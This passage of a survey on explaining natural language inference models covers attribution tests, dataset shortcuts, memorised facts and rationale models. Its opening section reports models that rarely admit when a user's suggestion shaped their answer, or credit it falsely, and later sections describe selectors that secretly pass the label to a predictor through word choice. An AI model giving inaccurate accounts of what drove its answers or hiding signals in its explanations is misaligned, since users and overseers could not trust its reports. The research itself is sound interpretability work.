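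Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, studied whether models can report which supplied information their answers depended on, and tried to train models that lacked this ability. They did not test NLI. Their questions came mainly from trivia and general-knowledge datasets, and the information was a whole item, such as a user's suggested answer or a retrieved passage, rather than individual words.

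To measure an item's influence, researchers had the model answer once with the item present and four times without it. The item counted as influential if the first answer matched it and at most one of the other four did. It counted as non-influential if the first answer didn't match it or if at least three of the others did. Cases where the first answer and exactly two of the others matched were left unscored. A model should name an item if and only if it was influential, so the score, called balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of influential items that the model named and the share of non-influential items that it left out. Guessing scores 0.50.

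Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two named suggestions more freely, but often wrongly:

| Model | Named when influential | Named when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

The last column follows from the other two. GPT-5 mini credits the user nearly as often when the suggestion made no difference as when it did, so its candid-looking reports carry almost no information about whether the suggestion mattered.

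Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned open models on their own responses, changing only the final line so that it named the item if it was influential in the removal test and read "none" otherwise. Balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and all four models they trained ended between 0.85 and 0.90. Training on the same responses with the final lines shuffled left Qwen3-8B at chance, so the gain came from the removal results rather than practice with the format. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge influence in its written reasoning, it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer that the user reads.

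A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it would score between 0.76 and 0.89 overall, close to the trained models. The rule does well because models seldom adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. It fails when the model would have given the suggested answer anyway. In those cases, the trained models still separated influential suggestions from the others. They were wrong on about one response in six. Training on user suggestions alone made their reports about other kinds of information less accurate.

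The same procedure could be used to train an inference model to report whether its label depended on the premise. An experimenter would run the model with and without the premise to find the correct answer. A model that answers "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "sleeping" would then have to report that its label did not depend on the premise. Extending this to words or clauses would be harder. If two clauses were each enough to support the label on their own, removing either one would leave the label unchanged, so the model would learn to answer "none" even though it had used the premise.

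## Tests in which the cause of the label is known

If experimenters already know what made a model choose its label, they can mark an extract right or wrong. An erasure test does not allow this, because it shows how the model responds to altered text, and experimenters can disagree about what that response implies about the original text. It is hard to be sure of the cause, however, because a model may not rely on a pattern in its training data even if the pattern predicts the label.

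### Shortcuts in inference data

In 2018, two groups independently trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues reached the 67% on SNLI mentioned earlier. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reached 69.0% on SNLI with a recurrent network and tested nine other datasets. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. The table shows four of them, with development data for MultiNLI.

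| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| SPR | Templates filled from earlier annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |

On SPR, the classifier beat the best published system, which scored 80.6%. Some of the clues are single words. Poliak and colleagues measured them with p(label | word), which is the share of hypotheses with a given label among those that contain the word. If 90 of 100 hypotheses with "sleeping" were contradictions, that share would be 0.9, and a model could label most of them correctly without reading a premise.

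These scores show that labels can be guessed, but not that a model with access to both sentences guesses them. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, a 2022 paper listed in the references of *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), makes this objection in its title. The premise swap described earlier can settle the question for a particular pair. If the label stays the same whatever the premise, the hypothesis determined it.

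When a model predicts a label from the hypothesis alone, any premise extract given to explain that label is a rationalisation, and a method that always returns the top k premise words will produce one. Hypothesis-only models are useful for finding these cases. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one on ELECTRA, an encoder model. In product-of-experts training, a second model trains alongside the biased model and learns little from pairs that the biased model already labels correctly.

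McCoy and colleagues built the HANS dataset in 2019 to test for a different shortcut, word overlap. Each hypothesis consists of words from its premise, as in the earlier pair about the president and the doctor, and about half of the hypotheses don't follow. A model that answers "entailment" to nearly all of them is probably matching words. Jiang and colleagues' experiment gave firmer evidence of word matching, since restricting which words BERT could match corrected most of its errors on such pairs.

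### Input reduction

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) looked at what a model does when only the supposedly unimportant words are removed. They kept the SNLI premise intact and repeatedly deleted the hypothesis word with the lowest gradient-times-input score, stopping before the label changed. To find the shortest possible hypothesis, they tried several low-scoring words at each step instead of only the lowest.

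On average, 1.5 words of the hypothesis remained. In one example, the premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". From the full hypothesis, the model predicted "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.977. When only "dancing" remained, it made the same prediction with a confidence of 0.706, although people in the premise are dancing.

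Feng and colleagues then showed people the original and reduced versions of pairs that the model had labelled correctly. The model's accuracy was 100% on both versions by construction.

| Correct label | Human accuracy on originals | Human accuracy on reduced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |

Feng and colleagues describe the reduced inputs as nonsensical, a description that fits the entailment pairs best. People still labelled 60.6% of the reduced contradictions correctly, so some of those single words were informative, perhaps because they named something absent from the photo.

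"Dancing" was sufficient for the label, but it needn't be what produced the label for the full sentence. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to the model's overconfidence on inputs it never learned to treat as uninformative. When they trained it to be unsure about reduced inputs, the average length of those inputs rose from 1.5 to 2.2 words and accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 85.7%. If hypothesis-only bias fully explained the result, this training should have lowered accuracy somewhat.

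They also found that deleting one unimportant word could change leave-one-out scores a lot. In a reading-comprehension question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. A heat map for the complete text therefore gives little information about which words would matter in a slightly shorter one.

### Tracing a label to training examples

A word-overlap shortcut is hard to show by highlighting, because every word of the hypothesis takes part in it. An alternative is to look for the training examples that taught the model the shortcut. Influence functions estimate how the model's confidence would change if one training example had been left out:

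influence(z) = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(test) is the model's loss for the label it predicted on the test pair, and L(z) is its loss on training example z. The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and the matrix H describes how the slope of the training loss changes as those parameters change. A positive score means the model would have been less confident in its predicted label without z.

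Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compared influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, with gradient times input. They trained BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs labeled entailment or non-entailment, and explained its labels for 30 HANS pairs. The influence formula is exact only for simpler models, so they checked it by retraining BERT with some examples removed. Removing the 10% with the highest influence lowered the model's confidence by 11.6 percentage points, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it.

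Han and colleagues deleted one token from each test input and recomputed the influence scores. If gradients and influence functions agreed, deleting the token that most supported the label should have changed the list of influential examples the most. The table shows the share of the 0.1% most influential training examples that stayed in the list, with a sentiment task for comparison.

| Token deleted | Sentiment | NLI |
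|---|---|---|
| Highest score for the label | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Middle score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Lowest score, counting against the label | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The expected pattern appeared for sentiment but not for inference, where the token that supposedly counted against the label mattered most. This disagreement doesn't show which method was wrong. Deleting a token from an inference pair can create a new inference problem, so the two lists may explain different decisions.

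In a more helpful example, the premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary", the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager", and the model correctly answered "entailment". The training examples that most supported this answer included an entailment pair in which both sentences were "Because you're having fun". Those that most opposed it included a non-entailment pair in which John says "that might be" in the premise and "that might be the case" in the hypothesis. Both fit a model that relies on shared words, since training on the first pair would strengthen that reliance and training on the second would weaken it. Highlighting words in the test pair couldn't have shown this.

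In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) retrieved influential training examples and highlighted the words in them that seemed to matter. They tested this on HANS pairs with high word overlap, using a BERT model trained on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs. Retrieval by similarity, followed by gradient highlighting, had a detection rate of 71.6%, compared with 37.9% for retrieval by a form of influence score and 16.7% for a random baseline.

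The higher figure may overstate how well similarity works, because training pairs that resemble a high-overlap test pair are likely to have high overlap themselves, whether or not they caused the error. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also acknowledge that they needed test data that contained the shortcut, so the method is best at confirming a shortcut that someone already suspects.

### Remembered facts and common words

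The shortcuts above come from inference datasets. Large language models bring others from pretraining, the stage in which they learn from vast amounts of general text. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B for two of these:

- Attestation bias: the model affirms a hypothesis because it remembers it as true.
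- Relative frequency bias: the model affirms a hypothesis because its verb phrase is more common in text than the premise's.

To test what a model had memorized, the researchers asked it whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving a premise. They then replaced the verb phrase of each premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the altered premise "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. Almost every "entailment" answer to the altered pairs is therefore a mistake, although a manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis.

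LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to make this mistake when they had called the hypothesis true. McKenna and colleagues also replaced the names in the original pairs, which leaves the correct label unchanged. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with other common names of the same type.

The next table divides the pairs by whether a guess based on memory would give the correct label. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect performance. In the last two columns, placeholders such as "location X" replace the names.

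| Model | Memory gives the right label | Memory gives the wrong label | Right label, placeholders | Wrong label, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Hiding the names narrows the gap for all three models, as expected if the names help them recall facts. The experiment can't distinguish memorizing a sentence from learning a fact more generally, since either could lead a model to label a hypothesis true.

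An extract can't show a memory, because the memory isn't in the input. Suppose an extract for the Texas pair shows "George Bush" and "Texas". This may be faithful, because the names triggered the memory, but a reader would assume that they only identify what the premise is about. Deleting the names would lower the model's confidence, so the erasure score would be much the same as if the model had used the premise. Comparing the model's output for the original premise with its output for a random one is more informative. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) likens the effect to hypothesis-only bias but traces it to pretraining instead of the labelled dataset, so a clean inference dataset wouldn't prevent it.

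The frequency effect was smaller. With random premises and placeholders for names, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis had the more common verb phrase. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) suggest in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* that this shortcut works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and inference often goes from specific to general, as from "whisper" to "talk". In WordNet, a database of word relations, the more general verb of each pair was about three times as frequent on average.

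Cheng and colleagues also tested whether training on inference data removes the bias. They fine-tuned four models on entailment graphs, a dataset of logically valid but counterfactual inferences, and tested them on different data. The scores are areas under a curve, where higher is better.

| Model | Frequency favours the right label: before | After | Frequency favours the wrong label: before | After |
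|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

The three smaller models improved by 7 to 18 points on pairs where the shortcut works and by no more than 2 points on pairs where it fails. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the models rely more on frequency. The results are consistent with this, but the two groups of pairs differ in more than frequency. Pairs in which the rare word is the general one may be harder for other reasons, and the experiment didn't change a word's frequency while keeping its meaning the same.

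Two later papers study the same conflict outside inference pairs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account in which a model follows an association that was more frequent in pretraining, even though the prompt favours another. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models can struggle to combine a counterfactual premise with stored facts, and that simple fine-tuning may not fix this. Some of its experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on a known set of facts, so the experimenters knew what was in memory without querying the model. Such models would suit a test of extracts for labels that come from memory.

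### Planted shortcuts and formal rules

A shortcut found in real data rarely controls every label. Film reviews sometimes contain a rating such as "6/10", and Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether a sentiment model used it. Changing the rating to the opposite extreme flipped the label for 38% of the test reviews. Integrated gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens for 78% of reviews, compared with 64% for plain gradients and 1.7% at random. When a method left the number out of the top five, it is hard to say whether the method was wrong, because the rating may not have mattered in some reviews.

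Experimenters can avoid this by planting the cause. For an inference model, the procedure might go as follows:

1. Add a meaningless token, say "zq", to the premises of some training pairs and label all of those pairs contradiction.
2. Train the model on these pairs together with ordinary ones.
3. Add "zq" to new pairs whose correct label is entailment, and keep those that the model now labels contradiction.
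4. Check whether each attribution method ranks "zq" first.

Step 3 matters because it shows that the token changed the label for that particular premise-hypothesis pair. In a harder version, "zq" in the premise and "vx" in the hypothesis would together signal contradiction, but either one alone would signal nothing. This would test whether explanations made of word pairs find a cause that is itself a pair of words.

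In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022), Bastings and colleagues planted both simple and combined shortcuts in single texts, such as film reviews, instead of sentence pairs. Some popular attribution methods did poorly even on the simple shortcuts. A method that passes these tests may still miss natural causes, because an unusual token that determines the label by itself is about the easiest cause to find.

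Jumelet and Zuidema used a rule, rather than a planted token, to determine the label. In their simplest task, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not. They trained a small recurrent network until it made no errors, which it could do only by comparing the first two symbols. A faithful method should therefore give that pair the strongest interaction. The table shows how highly each method ranked this pair. A score of 1 means the method always ranked it first, and 0.5 is what random interaction scores would produce. Each column uses a different replacement for the removed symbols.

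| Method | Zero vectors | Symbols from valid strings | Symbols from invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Keeping only the pair | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same method can score perfectly or no better than random, depending on what replaces the removed symbols. No method in the table scored perfectly with zero vectors, a common choice in practice. In a second task, with nested brackets, removing both symbols scored perfectly when each bracket was replaced by one of the other type.

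This ranking didn't hold for English. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, zero vectors gave some of the best agreement with the sentences' grammatical structure. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that either results on formal languages don't predict results on natural ones, or the English model relied less on grammatical structure than expected. They used only single strings, but a formal language of premise–hypothesis pairs would be easy to build. For example, a premise could entail a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis symbols appear in the premise in the same order. Explanations of inference models could then be checked against the known cause of each label.

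### The counterfactual test of Sia and colleagues

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, treat a free-text explanation as a claim about two terms. They rewrite the hypothesis according to that claim and check whether the model predicts the label that logically follows. If it doesn't, they call the explanation unfaithful to the model.

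In the table, A is the term in the hypothesis and B is the corresponding term in the premise. Sia and colleagues represent the neutral label using free logic, in which a statement can be neither true nor false.

| Original label | What the explanation claims | New hypothesis | Label the model must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A is the same as B | Put B in place of A | Entailment |
| Contradiction | A is not B | Put B in place of A | Entailment |
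| Neutral | B does not imply A | Put B in place of A | Entailment |
| Neutral | B does not imply A | Keep A, in the explanation's words | Neutral |

For example, the hypothesis "There are people playing the piano" contradicts a premise in which they play something else. The explanation is that they are playing woodwind instruments and not the piano. The model must then predict entailment for the new hypothesis, "There are people playing woodwind instruments". For the neutral hypothesis "Two kids walk home from school", the explanation is that kids walking down a sidewalk are not necessarily going home from school. The model must predict entailment for the claim that two kids are walking down a sidewalk and neutral for the claim that they are going home from school.

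A language model with 2.7 billion parameters did the rewriting in two steps. It first extracted A and B from the explanation and then edited the hypothesis, guided by 20 worked examples per label. The score for an explanation is

FTC = 1 − d(p(model's label), p(required label))

where d is a distance between the two sets of label probabilities. Across the three labels and the choices of d, this score separated cases where people and the model agreed on a new hypothesis from cases where they disagreed with a strength of 0.58 to 0.75, where 1 is complete separation. These figures leave out cases in which people didn't give the logically required label themselves. With those included, the results were negative, which Sia and colleagues attribute to poor human explanations.

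The rule for contradiction assumes that the explanation covers every conflict between the premise and the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is "A woman is sleeping indoors" and the hypothesis is "A man is running outdoors". The explanation "A man is not a woman" gives the new hypothesis "A woman is running outdoors", which still contradicts the premise. A model that correctly predicts contradiction fails the test, even if the explanation was one of the model's actual reasons.

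Passing the test is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A competent model will accept "There are people playing woodwind instruments" however it reached its first answer, so passing shows only that the explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour, not that it describes the cause. A word-matching model would also pass, because the rewriting copies words from the premise into the hypothesis. Sia and colleagues knew about this problem and used photographs instead of sentences as premises when they validated the score.

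The test requires a relation between the two terms, which an ordinary extractive explanation doesn't include. Span pairs with labelled relations, like the human annotations in SpanEx, would provide it. For example, if an explanation marks "inspects" and "sleeping" as conflicting, the new hypothesis is "The man is inspecting a uniform".

### Swapping hidden states

The tests so far change the text or the training data. Experimenters can also change the vectors inside the network while it reads an unaltered pair. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on two pairs, copy one internal vector from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. Beforehand, they propose what steps the model takes and use this account to predict the label the first run will produce after the change.

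This invented test is for a model that might separately compute which of two words is more general and whether the sentences are negated.

| Run | Premise and hypothesis | More general word | Negated | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "He has a poodle" / "He has a dog" | In the hypothesis | No | Entailment |
| Second | "He has no dog" / "He has no poodle" | In the premise | Yes | Entailment |
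| First, with a vector from the second | "He has a poodle" / "He has a dog" | In the premise (copied) | No | Neutral (predicted) |

Both original labels are entailment, so a change to neutral can't come from copying over the second run's answer. Such a change would suggest that the copied vector carries the relation between the two words and that a later step combines this relation with negation. Removing "poodle" or "no" from the text could show that these words matter, but not that the model represents the relation as a separate step. This kind of experiment can provide evidence about how a model gets from its evidence to the label, which a set of highlighted words can't establish.

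Geiger and colleagues applied the method to inference models in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They generated sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", whose labels follow from a known tree of logical steps. A BERT-based model carried out parts of that tree, while a simpler network showed no sign of doing so. Geiger and colleagues had to search for the vectors that matched each step, but they later replaced this search with distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the network's vectors that behaves like the proposed step. They tested it on tasks including SNLI-style sentences with one word swapped for a more general or more specific one, much like the poodle example.

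A match is harder to interpret when the search allows more flexible mappings. Sutter and colleagues argued in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, with a flexible enough mapping, an experimenter can match almost any network to almost any algorithm, including networks with random weights that can't do the task. Swapping vectors can also put a network into a state that no real text would produce, so the out-of-distribution problem arises inside the model as well.

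A more basic difficulty with natural data is specifying the sequence of steps that the method tests. The experimenter can write this sequence down for generated sentences, but the steps for the flooded match would have to include what it means to call off a match and what a flooded pitch usually leads to, and people might divide that knowledge in many ways. An experimenter could still test one step, such as whether the model represents "called off" and "not played" as equivalent, by replacing a vector with the corresponding one from a pair in which the match went ahead.

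## Models that compute the label from the extract

An attribution method explains a finished model, so an experimenter has to test whether the extract affected the label. Another approach is to build a model that computes its label only from the extract. By contrast, the extract in Yuan and colleagues' cross-lingual system came from a side branch that the label didn't depend on. The models below use the extract to compute the label, but in most of them the rest of the input can still affect it.

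### Select-then-predict models

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the select-then-predict design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). One network, the selector, reads the whole input and chooses some of its words. A second network, the predictor, receives only those words and returns the label. The extract must be short but sufficient for the prediction.

Let zᵢ be 1 if the selector keeps word i and 0 if it drops it, and let x ⊙ z be the input with the dropped words blanked out. Training minimises the average of this loss over the selections that the selector makes:

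−log p(y | x ⊙ z) + λ₀ Σᵢ zᵢ + λ₁ Σᵢ |zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁|

The first term is large when the predictor gives the correct label y a low probability. The second counts the words kept, because otherwise the selector could keep everything. The third counts switches between kept and dropped words, which favours unbroken phrases. In "The match was called off at noon", the last two terms add up to 2λ₀ + 2λ₁ if the selector keeps "called off", and 2λ₀ + 4λ₁ if it keeps "match" and "off".

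The selector is hard to train because it must either keep or drop each word. A tiny change in its parameters usually leaves every choice the same, so there is no gradient to follow. Averaging over all selections would provide one, but n words have 2ⁿ selections, too many to average over in practice. Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, the trial-and-reward algorithm that DocInfer also uses.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced each yes-or-no choice with a number from 0 to 1 that often lands exactly on 0 or 1. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b. The program then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

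k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = l + (r − l)k

z = min(1, max(0, t))

The constants l and r lie just below 0 and just above 1. With a = b = 0.5, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06, so z = 0. A draw of 0.5 gives z = 0.58, and a draw of 0.9 gives t = 1.08, so z = 1. About 16% of draws give exactly 0 and 21% give exactly 1. Between 0 and 1, z changes smoothly with a and b, so the model can be trained with ordinary gradient methods. However, some words get through at partial strength, so the extract isn't always a clean set of words.

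For SNLI, Bastings and colleagues chose pairs of words, one from the premise and one from the hypothesis. They thought it made no sense to choose words from each sentence independently, because the label depends on how the two sentences interact. They took a model that compares every premise word with every hypothesis word and replaced each attention weight with one of these z values. The trained model kept 8.5% of the pairs and was 85.5% accurate, compared with 86.5% for ordinary attention.

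This resembles the alignment grids of Jiang and colleagues, except that the model learns its links during training. It shares the weakness that hypothesis-only bias could remain, because hypothesis words with no links still reach the classifier in the usual version of this attention model.

### Joint training in REFER

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, trained an extractor and a classifier together. The extractor scores every token and keeps the top k%. To get a gradient through that choice, they compare the tokens the extractor selects now with those it would select if the scores moved in a direction that lowers the loss. The loss has four parts:

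- The ordinary classification loss on the full input.
- A sufficiency term, which grows if the classifier does worse with only the extract.
- A comprehensiveness term, which grows if the classifier does too well without the extract.
- A plausibility term, which grows as the scores depart from the human marks.

The table shows the results on e-SNLI with and without the last three terms.

| Measure | Classification loss only | All four parts |
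|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.47% | 90.33% |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.059 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.243 | 0.329 |
| Overlap with human marks (F1) | 0.254 | 0.792 |

The erasure scores did improve, as expected, since the training optimised them. The comprehensiveness term may also train undesirable behaviour. In the flooded match, a good model should stay fairly confident without clause 1, but REFER's training would push it to become less confident.

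Ghasemi Madani and Minervini describe the classifier as predicting from the selected words, but their equations compute the classification loss on the full input. If the label also comes from the full input, REFER is an ordinary classifier trained to do well on erasure tests. Its extracts were less sufficient when the label was wrong (0.157, compared with 0.049 when it was right), which is when a user most needs an explanation. Accuracy on HANS, which tests for word-overlap shortcuts, fell slightly with the added terms, from 67.1% to 66.1%, so learning to highlight the words people mark evidently didn't remove the shortcut.

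### How a selector can pass on the label

In a true select-then-predict model, the predictor never receives the dropped words. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe this as a guarantee that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction. But the selector has read that text, and its choice of words can pass information about it to the predictor.

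*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives an example in which the selector picks the first word of a text if the label is positive and the first two if it is negative, so the predictor only has to count the words. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves a more general result. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many words as labels, the selector can convey the label by selecting at most one word. A penalty on length makes this the best solution, because no informative extract could be shorter.

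For the flooded match, a selector could pass on only "The" for entailment, only "match" for neutral and only "was" for contradiction. Readers would notice that something was wrong with such an extract. They would be less likely to notice what Jacovi and Goldberg call a dominant selector, which chooses a label for one reason and passes on plausible words that lead the predictor to the same label. In their film review example, the selector chooses the label because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed".

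Inference data can produce such a code without anyone designing it. The e-SNLI workers marked no words in the premise for neutral pairs. A selector trained on their marks would learn to do the same, and the blank premise would then reveal the label to the predictor.

Jacovi and Goldberg studied models that classify single texts. They trained a classifier to predict each model's label from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On a news dataset with four topics, where random guessing is 25% accurate, the classifier was 41.4% accurate for Lei and colleagues' design and 42.4% for Bastings and colleagues' design. It was still 35.4% accurate for FRESH, which trains the selector and predictor separately. The positions therefore contain information about the label, though Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictor uses it.

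Other evidence suggests the problem is avoidable. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), the experimenters altered reviews so that articles such as "the" revealed the label. All the select-then-predict models were over 97% accurate, and all but one selected the articles nearly perfectly. The exception, one of the two models that had to select the least text, mostly selected the first few words.

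A bad selection can also reinforce itself. If the predictor fits poor extracts early in training, it performs best on similar ones, which rewards the selector for producing them. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this interlocking. Liu and colleagues argue that the selector can create false cues even in clean data. In their example, it picks a full stop from positive beer reviews but not from negative ones, and the predictor learns that a full stop means "positive".

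Their main experiment is less convincing. They trained a predictor on a random 10% of each review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so the fragments contained little evidence. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests it had memorised the training fragments. Memorisation is also a problem, but it doesn't show that a selector had encoded the labels.

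### Attempts to stop the signalling

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) accepts that the selector needs the label and has it predict the label explicitly. An adversary then checks the unselected text for useful information, and training discourages the selector from leaving any there. This should make extracts more complete, but the selector's prediction still comes from the full input, and the extract doesn't explain that prediction.

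Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a third network that selects words to push the predictor toward a wrong label. They train the predictor to give every label the same probability on those words. If a full stop has become a false cue for "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review, and the predictor learns to ignore it. They tested this method on text classification and graph data. It could be harder to apply to inference, because the sentences in a contradiction pair often contain fragments that do match. Selecting "A man" from one sentence and "The man" from the other might lead the predictor to answer "entailment", and it isn't obvious that the predictor should unlearn that.

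Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to change the order of the steps:

1. The predictor labels the full input.
2. The selector chooses words that support this label.
3. The predictor checks that those words alone produce the same label.

The selector can no longer influence the label, and accuracy doesn't drop. The predictor also trains on randomly highlighted texts, so that extracts resemble its training inputs. But the model no longer computes its label from the extract, which was the original attraction of the design. We know only that the extract is enough for the label, which an ordinary sufficiency test could also show.

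### A label for each span of the hypothesis

Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, avoid a selector by labelling every part of the hypothesis. Their model works as follows:

1. A program cuts the hypothesis after each noun phrase. It also joins neighbouring spans into longer ones, in case the meaning depends on the combination.
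2. For each span, BERT reads the whole premise and that span, with the rest of the hypothesis masked.
3. The model gives the span a contradiction score and a neutral score, each from 0 to 1.
4. If any span has a contradiction score above 0.5, the label is contradiction. Otherwise, if any span has a neutral score above 0.5, the label is neutral. If neither happens, the label is entailment.

In their example, the premise is "the man in the black wetsuit is walking out of the water", and the hypothesis adds a surfboard. The scores here are invented, and the table leaves out the longer spans.

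| Hypothesis span | Contradiction score | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|
| "a man" | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "in a wetsuit" | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| "walks out of the water" | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| "carrying a surfboard" | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The label is neutral because no contradiction score passes 0.5 and one neutral score, for "carrying a surfboard", does. This approach suits neutral pairs well because the model flags each unsupported phrase separately. In one test pair about two women embracing, it flagged as unsupported the claims that they were sisters, that they were saying goodbye and that they had just eaten lunch.

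SNLI has no span labels, so Stacey and colleagues applied the same logic in reverse, using each pair's label to train the span scores. For a neutral pair, training pushes the highest neutral score towards 1 and the highest contradiction score towards 0. For an entailment pair, it pushes both towards 0. For a contradiction pair, it raises the highest contradiction score and ignores the neutral scores, because the hypothesis may also contain unsupported claims.

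The model's accuracy on SNLI was 90.33%, compared with 90.77% for ordinary BERT. To check the spans, Stacey and colleagues took the human marks in e-SNLI that formed one unbroken phrase in the hypothesis. They found every model span that contained the whole phrase and compared the span's label with the correct label for the pair. The two labels agreed 84.8% of the time, or 87.9% if training sometimes hid the longer spans. Adding the human marks to training raised agreement only to 88.3%. This is a lenient measure of plausibility, because a long span can contain the marked phrase and much else.

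The explanation is incomplete. The model predicts entailment when it flags no spans, so no particular span is responsible for that label. BERT also processes each span together with the entire premise, so the explanation doesn't show which part of the premise mattered.

### Checking each fact in the premise

Fact-level models divide the premise instead. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, had GPT-3 list the facts in each premise. Their model, FGLR, encodes each fact separately with the whole hypothesis and applies different rules:

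- If any fact contradicts the hypothesis, the label is contradiction.
- Otherwise, if any single fact entails the whole hypothesis, the label is entailment.
- Otherwise, the label is neutral.

The default is now neutral because one fact can be enough for entailment, whereas every part of a hypothesis needs support. The second rule also prevents the model from combining facts. Suppose the hypothesis for the flooded match were "The match was called off and the players went home". Clause 1 supports the first half and clause 3 the second, but neither entails the whole hypothesis, so the model would probably label the pair neutral even though the full premise entails the hypothesis.

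Stacey and colleagues partly get around this by giving the language model the hypothesis and asking it for extra facts. For example, one hypothesis is that an album reached number 23 in 1992. The first list of facts gives the release date and the chart position separately, and the extra fact combines them in one sentence. These extra facts account for just under half of FGLR's improvement over a simpler version. But some of the reasoning then happens inside the language model, where the rules can't reveal it. The facts also aren't extracts, so a reader has to check that the premise contains them.

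### One forward pass through JEDI

Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, replaced the written facts with spans of the premise. Their model, JEDI, needs no language model to write text when it labels a pair. Its spans are often about the size of an elementary discourse unit, but it learns where they begin and end. For the flooded match, the pass would go like this:

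1. **Encoding.** An encoder reads a start marker, the premise, a separator and the hypothesis together. JEDI keeps the vectors for the two markers and the premise words and discards those for the hypothesis words.
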